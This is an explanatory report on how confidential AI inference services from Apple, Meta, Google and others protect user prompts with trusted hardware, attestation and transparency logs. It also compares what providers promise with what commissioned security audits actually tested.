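# Verifying the security and privacy claims of confidential AI inference servers

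## What a confidential inference server is

A confidential inference server is a computer that runs an AI model on people's data behind technical barriers meant to stop the server's own operator from reading that data. Inference is the use of a trained model to turn a prompt into output, such as a summary or an answer. Apple introduced a service of this type, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. Meta has since built Private Processing for WhatsApp, Google has built Private AI Compute, and the Canadian company Cohere added an encrypted version of its business service in September 2026. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it is also testing private inference.

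Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes the goal as data that is "only readable within servers that can prove themselves trustworthy". The server can supply only a cryptographic signature over the identity of its software, so people have to investigate separately whether that software deserves trust.

### Why the server has to read the prompt

Encryption has protected data on disk and on the network for years. According to Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, that protection stops when a model starts to process a prompt, which then sits in the machine's memory as plain text. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the company that supplies the machines in an ordinary cloud service can read anything in that memory.

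User data can leak without malice. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* gives two mundane examples. A load balancer, which spreads incoming traffic over many servers, may end up logging thousands of requests during troubleshooting, or an administrator backing up a live server during an outage may accidentally copy user data.

Messaging services such as iMessage avoid the problem by using end-to-end encryption, but only because their servers just pass messages on. A language model has to do arithmetic on the text, turning the prompt into numbers and multiplying them, layer after layer, by its weights, the billions of learned values that make up the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) concludes that this computation needs full access to the inputs, outputs and weights.

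### What it would cost to compute on encrypted data

In theory, cryptography could keep a user's data secret during inference. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a server compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, and only the user can decrypt the result. Multi-party computation (MPC) splits the work among several independent parties, each of which handles only scrambled fragments, and the data stays secret unless enough of them collude. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a review of Google's system by the security firm NCC Group, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) judged FHE too slow for AI "by many orders of magnitude" and MPC infeasible in practice. They added that modern AI inference is "millions to billions of times more computationally intensive" than the simple jobs these techniques can already do, such as generating a digital signature. That last figure compares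 the workloads themselves and doesn't estimate how much encryption slows a model down.

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) surveys 62 systems that run language models and similar models under FHE, MPC or a mix of the two. The largest model in the survey under conventional protection had 13 billion parameters, so the paper projects the time and data transfer for one with 70 billion, which is still far smaller than the leading models. Each token, or word fragment, would take between about two minutes and several hours, compared with tens of milliseconds without encryption, a difference of three to five orders of magnitude. Faster chips would not close the whole gap, because the parties in the interactive protocols would have to exchange 18 to 58 gigabytes per token, which would take at least 24 minutes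 over a 100-megabit-per-second connection.

FHE is getting faster, though. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters took 366 seconds to read a 128-token prompt on one H100, a data-centre GPU. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut the same step to 94.5 seconds on one H100, and to 21.6 seconds on eight GPUs of a different type. These times don't include generating any of the answer. With MPC, the first system to handle a 7-billion-parameter model took about five minutes per generated token, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). The hardware methods that providers actually use are far faster, with overhead below 7 percent in benchmarks cited by *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026).

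A newer cryptographic method avoids most of the overhead. In *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), the user's machine adds random-looking masks to its numbers, the server multiplies the masked numbers by the model's weights, and the user's machine removes the masks and does the remaining steps itself. The method requires a model with public weights. It also requires a network round trip for each delegated multiplication, which rules out a phone on a slow mobile connection. Merbaum and colleagues suggest using it inside data centres, where a protected GPU could hand heavy work to unprotected ones, though the protected GPU would still hold the plain text.

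### One request, from phone to GPU and back

Providers have therefore turned to trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are hardware-isolated areas whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read or change. A TEE often contains a confidential virtual machine (CVM), a complete virtual computer with its own operating system. The rest of the machine is called the host, and it includes the hypervisor, the program that starts virtual machines. The provider or its cloud supplier controls the host, so designers treat it as a possible attacker.

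Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) documents the whole route a request takes, for example when someone asks WhatsApp to summarise the unread messages in a group chat.

The messages start out readable on the phone. Before sending any of them, the phone collects an anonymous credential, which shows that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app without identifying the user. The phone then opens a connection through a relay that a separate company runs. That company learns the phone's network address but doesn't have the key to decrypt the contents.

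Meta's gateway receives the traffic without the phone's address, and the session inside is still encrypted. Meta's load balancer picks a server by region, cluster and load, with no information about the user. The separation holds only as long as the two companies don't pool what they know. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) states the same condition for Apple's relay.

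Before sending the chat, the phone asks the chosen CVM to identify its software and continues only if the answer passes the phone's checks. It then encrypts the messages with a key that only the phone and that CVM hold.

The messages next become readable in the orchestrator, a CVM that coordinates the models and runs on an AMD processor. The processor encrypts the CVM's memory with keys that never reach the host, so an administrator who copied that memory from outside would get only ciphertext. The program inside the CVM can still read everything in that memory.

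The orchestrator sends the text over another encrypted and checked connection to a CVM with an NVIDIA H100 attached. When this CVM boots, it compares a signed report from the GPU with reference values from NVIDIA, and it shuts down if they differ. The text is encrypted on its way from the processor to the GPU, then decrypted inside the GPU, where it is less well protected. Meta acknowledges that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory and that the NVLink connections between H100s are also unencrypted. It relies instead on the chip's packaging, the speed of the links and the current lack of commercial equipment for tapping them. Someone with physical access and the right tools might be able to read data at this stage.

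The server sends the summary back encrypted with a key that only it and the phone hold, either by the same channel or through WhatsApp's ordinary chat servers, which cannot decrypt it. The server should then keep nothing. The orchestrator has no database, and Meta has switched off the persistent key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that can speed up later requests. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for an open confidential inference service, cites research showing that the contents of such a cache are enough to reconstruct a user's prompt.

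Other providers route requests differently. Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered Apple's client software and found that it sends a request to summarise a text to Private Cloud Compute but keeps proofreading on the device. The software makes this choice without telling the user. Apple originally ran Private Cloud Compute only on its own chips, but it announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* in June 2026 that some of the work now runs on Google Cloud, with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Google's own system processes the text on TPUs, AI chips designed by Google. The answer then passes through another protected server, which can also read it and filters it for policy violations and copyrighted content.

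### Releasing data only to identified software

The isolation does little to protect the chat if the phone sends it to the wrong machine. When a CVM starts, the processor computes a cryptographic hash, called the measurement, of the software that loads first. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters that software. Each layer of software then checks the hash of the next, up to the application that handles the text.

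The processor puts the measurement into a report with the machine's firmware versions and security settings, and signs the report with a secret key specific to that chip. The signed report is the attestation. Certificates from AMD link the signing key to AMD, so the phone can check that the processor is genuine.

The report also includes a hash of the public key that the CVM created for this connection. Without the hash, a dishonest operator could show the phone a genuine report from one machine but receive the messages on another.

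The phone compares the fingerprint with the entries in a transparency log, a public, append-only record of the software releases that clients will accept. The internet company Cloudflare keeps the log for Meta's system. If Meta tried to run a doctored version against a single user, the phone would refuse to connect unless Meta had added that version to the log, where outsiders could notice it.

Together, these pieces let the client, meaning the user's device or app, release its data only to software it can identify. Apple says that in its system, the device makes the key to a request available only to servers whose attested measurements match a release in the public log.

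Google's system applied the rule less directly when NCC Group reviewed it in 2025. The phone encrypted its data to a fixed public key, and Google's internal systems let a server use the matching private key only after checking the server's attestation. The phone therefore relied on Google's check, an arrangement Google describes as "transitive trust" between its servers. Anderson and colleagues found that it gave users a high level of protection from malicious insiders, but that Google as an organisation could still choose to expose the data.

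Even a direct check requires the phone to trust some parts it cannot verify. The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the privacy claim to hold. In Meta's case it includes the AMD processor, the NVIDIA GPU, the operating system inside the CVM and the application. What it includes is partly a design decision. On Google Cloud, Apple also counts the host's software, because it does not want to rely on the hardware barrier alone against an attacker who controls the host. *OpenPcc* objects to designs in which the company that runs the service also supplies the hardware that attests to it, as Apple does in its own data centres. Buying chips from AMD or Intel separates the two roles, though the user must then trust the chipmaker.

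### An identified program can still leak

An attestation identifies the program that is running, but it is not evidence that the program is safe. A summarising service could, for example, send a copy of every chat to a server outside the CVM. If the provider entered that program in the log and ran it on genuine hardware, every signature would be valid and the phone would send it the messages.

Someone therefore has to read the code that runs on the server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the program inside the TEE must be able to decrypt the user's input to run the model. They want all parties to be able to audit its source code for leaks and then confirm that the compiled program matches the source. The audit also has to cover deletion. Dittmar and colleagues note that a cryptographic protocol alone cannot force a server to delete a request, so deletion depends on the software.

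Even in a program with no malicious code, a bug in the code that parses requests could let an attacker take control from inside the protected area, where memory encryption doesn't help. Old releases with known vulnerabilities are also dangerous because they still produce valid attestations after the provider has replaced them. Meta's releases therefore carry expiry dates, and its servers must show the phone a current list of withdrawn versions.

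Researchers who test such a server work on one link of this chain at a time. Some feed the client a stale or forged attestation to see whether it refuses. Others compare the logged fingerprint with code they can read, or run the server software themselves and watch what it stores and sends out. Some analyze traffic to see what an observer could learn about a user without decrypting anything, and others attack the hardware to extract data or keys from the chips. The links depend on one another. If an attacker extracts a chip's attestation key, for instance, the log check no longer proves which code is running, because the attacker can sign a report that names any release in the log while running something else.

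## What providers promise

Apple, Meta and Google promise in nearly the same words that nobody except the user can access the user's data, not even the company that runs the service. A promise that broad is hard to test. When Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC), it split the promise into five requirements, each narrow enough that a researcher could look for a case that violates it. Meta and Google make most of the same promises, but their wording differs in ways that matter to a tester.

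### Apple's five requirements

*Stateless computation* means that a PCC server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it after responding, even in logs or for debugging. The inference program deletes a request's data when the request is complete. In case a bug leaves something behind, the server periodically recycles the areas of memory that handle user data. The Secure Enclave, a security processor built into Apple's chips, generates new random encryption keys for the server's data volume at every reboot and never saves the old ones, so any file left on the volume is readable only until the next reboot.

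*Enforceable guarantees* cannot depend on staff following rules or on equipment that nobody has examined. Apple wants to be able to constrain and analyse every component that the privacy claim depends on. It never gives load balancers and similar equipment the keys to a request, so the claim does not depend on them. The server can run only code that Apple has signed in advance, and nobody can add to that code while the server is on.

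*No privileged runtime access* rules out the special access to live machines that cloud engineers usually keep for outages. PCC servers have no remote shell, no debugging tools and no general-purpose logging, so engineers see only a fixed set of metrics and log entries that Apple has specified and reviewed beforehand. The requirement also forbids any way of widening access later by loading more software.

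*Non-targetability* assumes that some attack will succeed. For example, someone who tampers with a single server before it reaches the data centre must not be able to steer a chosen user's requests to it. Apple, like Meta, uses a relay and an anonymous credential to hide who sent a request. The load balancer picks a small group of servers without receiving the user's identity, and the device encrypts the request only for that group, so one compromised server can decrypt only a small share of the traffic. To make tampering expensive, Apple takes high-resolution images of the components before it seals each server, and checks the machines again on arrival with an outside observer present.

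*Verifiable transparency* requires that researchers can check the other guarantees and confirm that the production servers run the software they checked. For every release in its public log, Apple promises to publish the binary, the compiled program that the servers run, within 90 days or once the relevant software updates are available, whichever comes first. A release could therefore handle requests for up to three months before outsiders can examine it. Apple publishes source code only for some security-critical parts.

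### How Meta and Google word the same promises

The third version of Meta's white paper on Private Processing, published in October 2026, includes promises about user control that Apple's list lacks. The AI features must be optional, the app must show when a request goes to Private Processing, and Meta must not be able to trigger the sharing of messages by itself.

Meta defines an enforceable guarantee more loosely than Apple does. Under Meta's definition, an attempt to weaken the protection must either make the system fail without receiving any data or be publicly discoverable, so a breach is allowed if outsiders could find out about it. Apple says it aims for a guarantee that is "entirely technically enforceable", but it also relies partly on public exposure, because its log cannot stop it from listing a bad release. A tester of Meta's system has to check both that the phone refuses altered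 software and that someone would notice a harmful release in the log.

Meta also discloses less than Apple. Apple offers its binaries to the public, while Meta offers its own to "eligible researchers". Meta also keeps private its models and its system prompts, which are the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's text. Meta says that these private files contain no executable code, but a system prompt still influences what the model does with a chat.

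Meta promises that no other system can reach the data during processing, but it has no separate principle against privileged access. One channel between the host and the CVM stays open while the CVM runs, so that the host can deliver fresh copies of files such as the list of withdrawn software. Software inside the CVM validates each file before accepting it, and this validation is an obvious thing to test.

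In its technical brief of November 2025, Google promises that staff cannot reach user data even in "break glass" emergencies, when companies normally override their own access rules. It promises less about outside verification. At launch, it offered an external audit and a public ledger, where it publishes hashes of its server programs before they handle any traffic. It planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence later, and to open more of its code and binaries to inspection. *OpenPcc* judged Google's guarantees hard to verify because the software was closed and outsiders had no binary to inspect.

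All three services are live. The table follows Apple's list and gives the main mechanism that each company relies on.

| Promise | Apple, PCC | Meta, Private Processing | Google, Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | Server deletes data after the response; storage keys change at every reboot | No database or persistent cache; the phone resends the conversation history with each request | Server discards data when the session ends; rules block outgoing data by default |
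| Enforceable guarantees | Device encrypts to validated servers only; servers run only signed code | Phone connects only if the CVM's attestation passes its checks | Servers receive their keys only after Google's internal attestation check |
| No privileged runtime access | No remote shell, debugger or general-purpose logging | Encrypted CVM memory; few controlled paths in and out | CVMs for ordinary processors; no shell access on the TPU machines |
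| Non-targetability | Third-party relay, single-use credentials, a small group of servers per request | Third-party relay, anonymous credentials | Third-party relay, anonymous tokens |
| Verifiable transparency | Public log, published binaries, research tools | Log kept by Cloudflare; binaries for eligible researchers | Ledger of program hashes; external audit |

### The machines behind the promises

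Apple's original PCC servers use its own chips and the same security hardware as an iPhone. Their operating system is a stripped-down, hardened version of the foundations of iOS and macOS. Apple used Swift, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors, to write the software that receives and dispatches requests. The first stage of handling a request runs in a separate area of memory from the rest. The design leaves little for an attacker to exploit, but Apple supplies nearly all of it.

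Meta uses parts that any cloud company can buy. Its CVMs run on AMD processors with SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for encrypting a virtual machine's memory and keeping the hypervisor out. The models run on NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The CVM runs a standard Linux system from which Meta has removed all non-essential services, including the ordinary network interfaces. According to Meta, AMD's promise doesn't cover certain attacks, most prominently side channels, through which a neighbouring program can learn secrets from patterns of memory use. Meta has to defend against these attacks through its software and operations.

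Google also uses AMD's technology for the servers that receive and prepare requests, but its models run on TPUs, inside what *Private AI Compute* calls Titanium Intelligence Enclaves. These are not TEEs in the usual sense, but the technical brief describes a "hardened TPU platform" with properties "comparable to a typical TEE", citing a ban on unapproved software, the lack of shell access and the physical security of the data centres. Google designs the TPU, makes the Titan security chip that anchors the attestation, runs the internal key store and owns the data centres. AMD is the only outside chipmaker the brief names.

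### Private Cloud Compute on Google's machines

Until June 2026, PCC users had to trust Apple as chip designer, software author and data-centre operator, as well as the company that ran the relay. The extension to Google Cloud adds three more companies to that list. This extension handles the most demanding requests, such as complex reasoning and tasks in which the model uses software tools.

Intel supplies the processors and their TDX technology, which isolates CVMs much as SEV-SNP does on AMD chips. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) names NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs as the chips that run the models. Google supplies the building, the host and the Titan chip, which checks the hardware and software as the server starts. Apple keeps control of the PCC software, and its devices accept only releases that Apple has approved.

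NVIDIA says that on the server versions of its Blackwell chips, up to eight GPUs can work together over encrypted links. This closes a gap that Meta acknowledges in its H100 system. NVIDIA also says inference runs at up to 98 percent of the speed of an unprotected system.

Apple promises the same five properties on Google's machines and adds safeguards against its new partners. A public, append-only ledger lists all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet, so that nobody can secretly add a tampered-with machine. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A root of trust is the chip or key that all the other checks rely on. An attacker who stole an Intel key, for example, would still need to defeat the other vendor's check to pass off false software as genuine. The second check is less useful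 against a flaw that lets data escape from a genuine chip. If a user's request reaches a Blackwell GPU, its privacy there depends on NVIDIA's isolation, regardless of what Intel and Google have signed.

Google's host software could also have been a weak point. According to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, Apple and Google developed an open-source version of it for PCC so that outsiders can inspect it. Apple also puts the keys that servers use to prove their identity in a separate CVM that receives no outside input.

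Apple said in its June announcement that PCC on Google Cloud would be "gradually ramping" towards the complete set of protections over the summer preview. A safeguard missing in July could therefore have been part of the rollout, but the same gap after the preview would contradict the promise. NVIDIA is less careful in its announcement. It tells end users that "no one, not even the system's builders" can look at their data, but when it lists what the technology does, it claims only "helping" to establish trust and protect data.

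### Pilots, designs and smaller services

On November 25, 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman announced that a small group of business customers was testing Private Inference. The product is in alpha, and OpenAI has given no date for general release. According to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026), prompts and responses stay encrypted during processing inside "attested confidential environments" whose security customers can verify independently. Faisal's account does not identify the chips, the software that customers would check or any public log, so it describes a goal more than a testable promise. OpenAI planned a technical white paper for September 2026, but it was for Private Safety Processing, a companion system that looks for misuse.

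Anthropic has a design for confidential inference and says it is researching and building the technology. Its 2025 paper, published with Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, deals with three parties: the model's owner, the data's owner and the company that supplies the machines. The model's owner wants to keep the weights secret from the other two, and the data's owner wants the same for prompts and answers. The supplier wants to be able to assure both owners that it cannot read the weights, prompts or answers.

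A system can meet the model owner's needs without proving much to users. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the user's ability to audit the software as "optional". Without that ability, they write, the system may still process data confidentially, but users must trust the model owner that it does. If Anthropic sells a service built on this design, a customer would need to ask whether users can audit the software.

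The paper also describes two ways to protect data on an AI chip. The chip can have its own TEE, as the H100 does, or the system can attach a chip without one to the main processor's TEE. The paper excludes the security of links between AI chips, although large models usually need more than one chip.

Cohere's Model Vault has offered confidential computing since September 16, 2026. Each customer gets a dedicated deployment in a confidential virtual machine (CVM) on Intel or AMD processors, with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Cohere's director of serving inference told Kerner that data stays protected in memory and on the connections between processors and GPUs. The extent of that protection depends on the GPU, because the H100's memory and links are unencrypted.

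Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* says that an independent service, Intel Trust Authority, examines the evidence from each server. The examiner and the chipmaker are separate companies when the server has an AMD processor, but Intel is both when the processor is its own. Customers receive an attestation report with every answer, but Kerner found it unclear whether the check behind the report happens on each request or only when the server starts. Cohere plans to open-source the full serving software so that auditors can look for logging and leaks.

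Some smaller companies sell private inference as their main product. One is Phala, whose service is live and lets the customer's own software verify the server. According to Phala's *Private Inference*, the client requests an Intel attestation with a fresh nonce, a random value that shows the response isn't a replay of an old one, and verifies it locally before sending any data. The check ties the server to a particular release only if the customer has supplied a list of acceptable hashes. Without that list, the customer learns that the hardware is genuine, but not whether it is running an acceptable program.

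Tinfoil, also in operation, promises that its servers keep nothing between requests. It describes its software as open source and records releases in Sigstore, a public transparency log shared by many software projects. In *Private AI Built on Secure Hardware*, the company calls itself the only one on the market to offer confidential computing across several GPUs. Meta's white paper describes using several H100 GPUs together, though with unencrypted links, so Tinfoil's claim can hold only for services that businesses can buy.

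### Zero data retention is a policy

Many business customers already have a different kind of promise, called zero data retention. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises not to keep prompts or responses after processing a request, and not to let its staff review them. It makes an exception for images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps for manual review and reporting.

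The promise resembles Apple's stateless computation, but customers cannot check it. The server processes their prompts the same way it processes anyone else's, and no attestation shows which program handled them. Apple points out that a new version of such a service could accidentally start logging sensitive data without researchers detecting it. A contract may give customers a legal claim after a breach, but they can use it only if they find out about the breach.

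Providers can also change their policies. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for business customers who want to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Kerner cites reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after a change in its retention policy. Customers could not react this way if a provider broke its policy in secret. Apple could also change its retention policy, but its devices would reject the new software until Apple had entered it in the public log.

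Courts can order a provider to hand over any data it keeps. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* cites the *New York Times* copyright lawsuit, in which the court compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats. A provider that really deletes everything has no chats to hand over, so customers have good reason to want evidence of deletion.

OpenAI now sells both kinds of promise under one name, Private Intelligence. *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, lists Private Inference as one component and zero data retention with Private Safety Processing as the other. In the second component, automated systems check a customer's conversations for misuse and report only the type and severity of a problem to OpenAI. The conversations stay on the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's systems under encryption keys that the customer controls. The August announcement does not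 mention attestation for the systems that read the conversations.

凤凰网 reports that Anthropic announced a similar arrangement in September 2026. It stores the data in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's keys, and sends warnings of misuse directly to the customer. A customer can inspect that account and withdraw the keys, but neither step reveals what Anthropic's servers do with a prompt while the model is processing it.

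## Choosing the adversary, the access and the scope of a review

Nobody can test the promise "no employee can read a message" as it stands, because different employees would attack in different places. A system might stop an engineer who writes the server's code but not a technician who can open the server's case, or the reverse. Security reviewers therefore begin with a threat model, a written account of what a system has to protect, who might attack it and how.

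Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine Private Processing before its launch, and the firm's published report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), includes such a model. The reviewers drew on Mozilla's Rapid Risk Assessment and on guidance from the US standards agency NIST that starts from the data to be protected. They read Meta's design documents, held a call with its specialists and asked them further questions in a group chat.

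### From a promise to a test

The reviewers listed the system's components and grouped them into trust zones, between which the system has to control access. The phone app, the relay run by the network company Fastly, and Cloudflare's log are outside Meta's zone. Meta's zone contains the build system, the gateway, the service that issues anonymous credentials, and three kinds of server that handle readable text: the orchestrator, the predictor that runs the model, and the output guard, which checks each summary against Meta's standards. The reviewers listed each server's host and CVM separately, although both are on one physical machine, because the CVM has to keep the host out.

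Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) promises that "no one except the user's device or the selected TEEs can decrypt the request". To test this, a reviewer first identifies the chat text and the keys that decrypt it as what needs protection. The text is readable on the phone and in the three CVMs. The reviewer could then assume that the adversary is a Meta engineer with full control of the hosts.

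The engineer could try to read a CVM's memory from outside. A tester can imitate this by sending a message containing a unique random string, then searching for it in everything the host can reach, including its memory, disks, logs and network traffic. If the string appears in readable form, the promise is false.

The engineer could also start an altered CVM that copies every chat to a disk. The promise fails if the phone still sends its message. If the phone refuses, the engineer could add the altered version to Cloudflare's log and try again. The phone would then connect, and an employee could read the chat. But Meta's formal guarantee allows for an attack that outsiders can discover, so the reviewer has to decide beforehand whether this result breaks the promise or only tests whether anyone notices.

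The engineer could also leave the CVM's software unchanged and attack it with hostile input. A CVM gets its configuration files, virtual devices and clock from the host, and a mistake in handling any of them could give the engineer access. Hess and colleagues found two high-severity flaws of this type, which Meta has fixed.

Tests on the servers would miss a leak on the phone, where Meta also writes the software. The reviewers found nothing to stop the app's code from writing sensitive data, such as the anonymous credential, to logs that Meta engineers with the right permissions could read. Meta left this finding open, and its stated safeguards, code review and collecting little data, both depend on staff following rules.

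Recovering a single message would refute the promise, but failing to recover one is much weaker evidence that the promise holds. Hess and colleagues therefore report that they found no indication that user data was available to Meta during processing or that the servers kept it afterwards. They add that the promise holds only if nobody can extract secrets from any AMD processor that phones will accept, and if the code on those processors itself protects the data.

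### The adversaries in Trail of Bits' model

The threat model lists eight kinds of actor and what each can do. Meta's engineers and contractors are the most powerful. Between them, they can change the code, control the build system, administer the hosts and enter the data centres. A Fastly employee can watch encrypted traffic and influence its route. A Cloudflare employee can sign the fingerprint of a program that Meta never approved. Staff at AMD and NVIDIA can change the firmware and the attestation mechanism.

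The list also includes app-store staff, who influence which version of WhatsApp a person receives, and outside firms that see Meta's private models under a confidentiality agreement. Ordinary users can send crafted messages and measure response times. The last category, external attackers and researchers, includes anyone with the legal power to demand data.

The reviewers used these actors to build 22 attack scenarios, of which they considered 15 in scope. Every scenario that involves a chipmaker is out of scope, whether the company plants a weakness in its hardware or loses the root key behind all its attestations. Collusion between Meta and either Fastly or Cloudflare is also out of scope, so a Cloudflare employee who signs false log entries is in scope when acting alone but not when working with a Meta engineer.

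The first scenario in the review's scope is a Meta engineer, or a group of them, with lasting physical access to the servers. However, the reviewers excluded specialised physical attacks on the chips in Meta's data centres, such as disturbing a processor's power supply to cause an error that the attacker can exploit. They analysed no physical side channels and did not try to tamper with any hardware. An appendix describes what an attacker could gain from such attacks. Someone who extracted a chip's attestation key could forge reports about the software, and someone who extracted the key that a CVM uses for its connections could read user data for as long as phones accepted that key. The appendix recommends locked enclosures, tamper-evident seals and a way for phones to recognise machines that Meta owns.

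### What each level of access can show

Reviewers can find weaknesses in a design from public documents. Trail of Bits' *PCC*, a commentary from June 2024, relied only on Apple's announcement. The firm could see that Apple controlled the attestation keys. It could also ask whether Apple would ever train models on PCC, since the servers would no longer be stateless if they kept a model that retained traces of its training data. But it couldn't judge whether the permitted log entries were harmless without knowing which fields they contained.

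Anyone who owns a suitable device can get the client app. A researcher who takes it apart can learn what the app checks before it sends data, but not what the server does with the data afterwards. NCC Group also reviewed Private Processing for Meta. In *Security and Privacy Assessment*, Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) note that Meta considers its unpublished client code "publicly available" because people can download the compiled app. The reviewers expected verifying the app's behaviour this way to take significant analysis.

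Outsiders can search a published server image for code that stores or leaks a prompt. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the Virtual Research Environment, which runs on any Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. A researcher can download a Private Cloud Compute release, start it in a virtual machine, send prompts to demonstration models, and modify or debug the software. Apple had to adapt the kernel and boot process to run this way, and the Secure Enclave is virtual, so the tests do not cover the production hardware. They also cannot establish which program a server in a data centre is running.

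Reviewers under contract can read source code that the company keeps private and follow a message through every system that handles it. But they have to trust that the company deploys the code it gave them. Bakos Lang and colleagues worked from a snapshot taken at the start of their project and warned that the code at launch might differ. Anyone could compare the two if the build were reproducible, but Meta's CVM images were not.

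Access to the machines allows tests that reading code cannot replace. Hess and colleagues had access to deployed hosts and CVMs inside Meta's network, and could start a CVM under a hypervisor they had modified and observe how it behaved. However, Private Processing had not yet launched, so they were not testing the fleet that now handles people's chats.

Google gave its reviewers less access. NCC Group wanted to confirm that a crashing program would not leave a copy of its memory behind, but its consultants lacked permission to use Google's deployment systems. Instead, Google staff shared a screen, crashed three programs and showed that no such copy appeared. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that they had to trust Google's internal tools for this result. Outsiders cannot repeat the demonstration, whereas anyone with a suitable Mac can repeat a test on Apple's published images.

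### Three commissioned audits

The two reviews of Private Processing took place in the same half-year and covered much of the same code. Trail of Bits spent two of its 12 engineer-weeks on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code that handles chats. NCC Group spent nearly twice as long and organised its work around seven assurances that Meta specified.

| | Hess and colleagues, Meta | Bakos Lang and colleagues, Meta | Anderson and colleagues, Google |
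|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 12 engineer-weeks (about 60 working days), plus 5 days to check fixes | 115 person-days, including retests | 100 person-days, 15 of them for the public summary |
| Testing period | February 2025 | First half of 2025 | April to September 2025 |
| Main methods | Code review; tests on deployed machines | Code review; some tests in development environments | Review of architecture, code and configuration; demonstrations by Google |
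| Main exclusions | Physical attacks on chips; relay, log monitor and chip firmware | Services of outside companies; third-party code | AMD-based platform; phone apps |
| Findings | 28: 8 high, 4 medium, 4 low, 12 informational | 21, the most serious rated medium | 11: 3 medium, 4 low, 4 informational |
| Status | 16 resolved, 4 partly resolved, 8 open | 16 fixed, 1 not fixed, 4 risks accepted | All 11 listed as "reported" |

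The two firms' severity counts are not directly comparable, because Trail of Bits rates the severity of a flaw separately from the difficulty of exploiting it, while NCC Group combines the two, along with other factors, in a single score. For example, both firms noticed that log entries never expired, so an attacker could have kept using an old CVM image with known flaws. Meta fixed this problem, which NCC Group had rated a medium risk and Trail of Bits had rated informational.

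NCC Group reached a different conclusion on each of the seven assurances. It confirmed in the client code that only the user can start a summary, and it found no user data left in the back-end systems after processing. It judged attacks on a chosen individual infeasible, provided that Meta does not collude with a company such as Fastly or Cloudflare. Its conclusion on transparency was mostly negative, because full verification would require every file, including Meta's private models and system prompts, to be open source and covered by attestation.

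The firms also assessed physical attacks differently. In their summary, Bakos Lang and colleagues deem hardware attacks infeasible as long as the log includes each device's identity. But they later call attacks that extract secrets by disturbing the chip "a viable avenue of exploitation" that is unlikely to disappear. Hess and colleagues rated it a high-severity problem that phones could not tell Meta's own processors from others, and wanted physical safeguards as well as a list of those processors. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised hosts. The reviewers considered this a partial fix because outsiders cannot use the list to confirm that nobody has tampered with a chip.

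The other high-severity finding that Meta only partly resolved was the lack of a reproducible build. The eight findings it left open were all low-severity or informational, and it gave a reason for each. For example, it argued that matching requests to people by their timing would become difficult once the service had enough traffic.

The Google audit has larger gaps. It did not cover the phone apps, so users cannot learn from it whether the software on their own devices enforces the design. It also excluded the AMD platform, which keeps a Google administrator out of the memory of the servers that first receive requests. Anderson and colleagues claim full coverage for the last stage of testing, but they also say they quickly checked more than 370 connections to other Google services, with little background on what each one did. They could not confirm that user data reached only the three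 programs that Google had named.

None of the 11 findings in the public summary has a confirmed fix. Google replied that it was addressing two flaws that an attacker could use to overload the service. It said the risk of identifying users by timing was theoretical because many people send requests at once, which makes it hard to match a request to a person.

### A rogue insider or the whole company

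Anderson and colleagues judge Google's design to be strong against malicious insiders but not against Google "as a whole organization", and they base these two judgments on different evidence.

For the first half, the reviewers reasoned that data can escape only through the service that authorises Google's servers, the store that holds the keys, or the TPU hardware. Google manages each under separate procedures so that one dishonest employee cannot subvert it. This reasoning is based on the design, and the list of components in scope includes neither the authorising service nor the key store. The reviewers found the rules for administrators' access reasonable but did not analyse how Google implements them. They also thought that a lone insider could conceivably use timing to work out who had sent a request, though heavy traffic would make this difficult. The protection against insiders is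 therefore plausible, but the audit did not test several of the parts it depends on.

The second half describes an attack in which Google could make its authorising service approve an altered server that sends copies of user data elsewhere. The reviewers call Google's power to expose data "logically unavoidable", because some chip has to process readable text and the chip's maker could always build in a leak. This is true of the TPU, which Google designs, but less convincing for the altered server, which would run on an AMD processor. If Google's phones checked AMD's attestation against an outside log, as WhatsApp does, Google would have to publish the altered program or expose the data another way, such as by changing the phone software.

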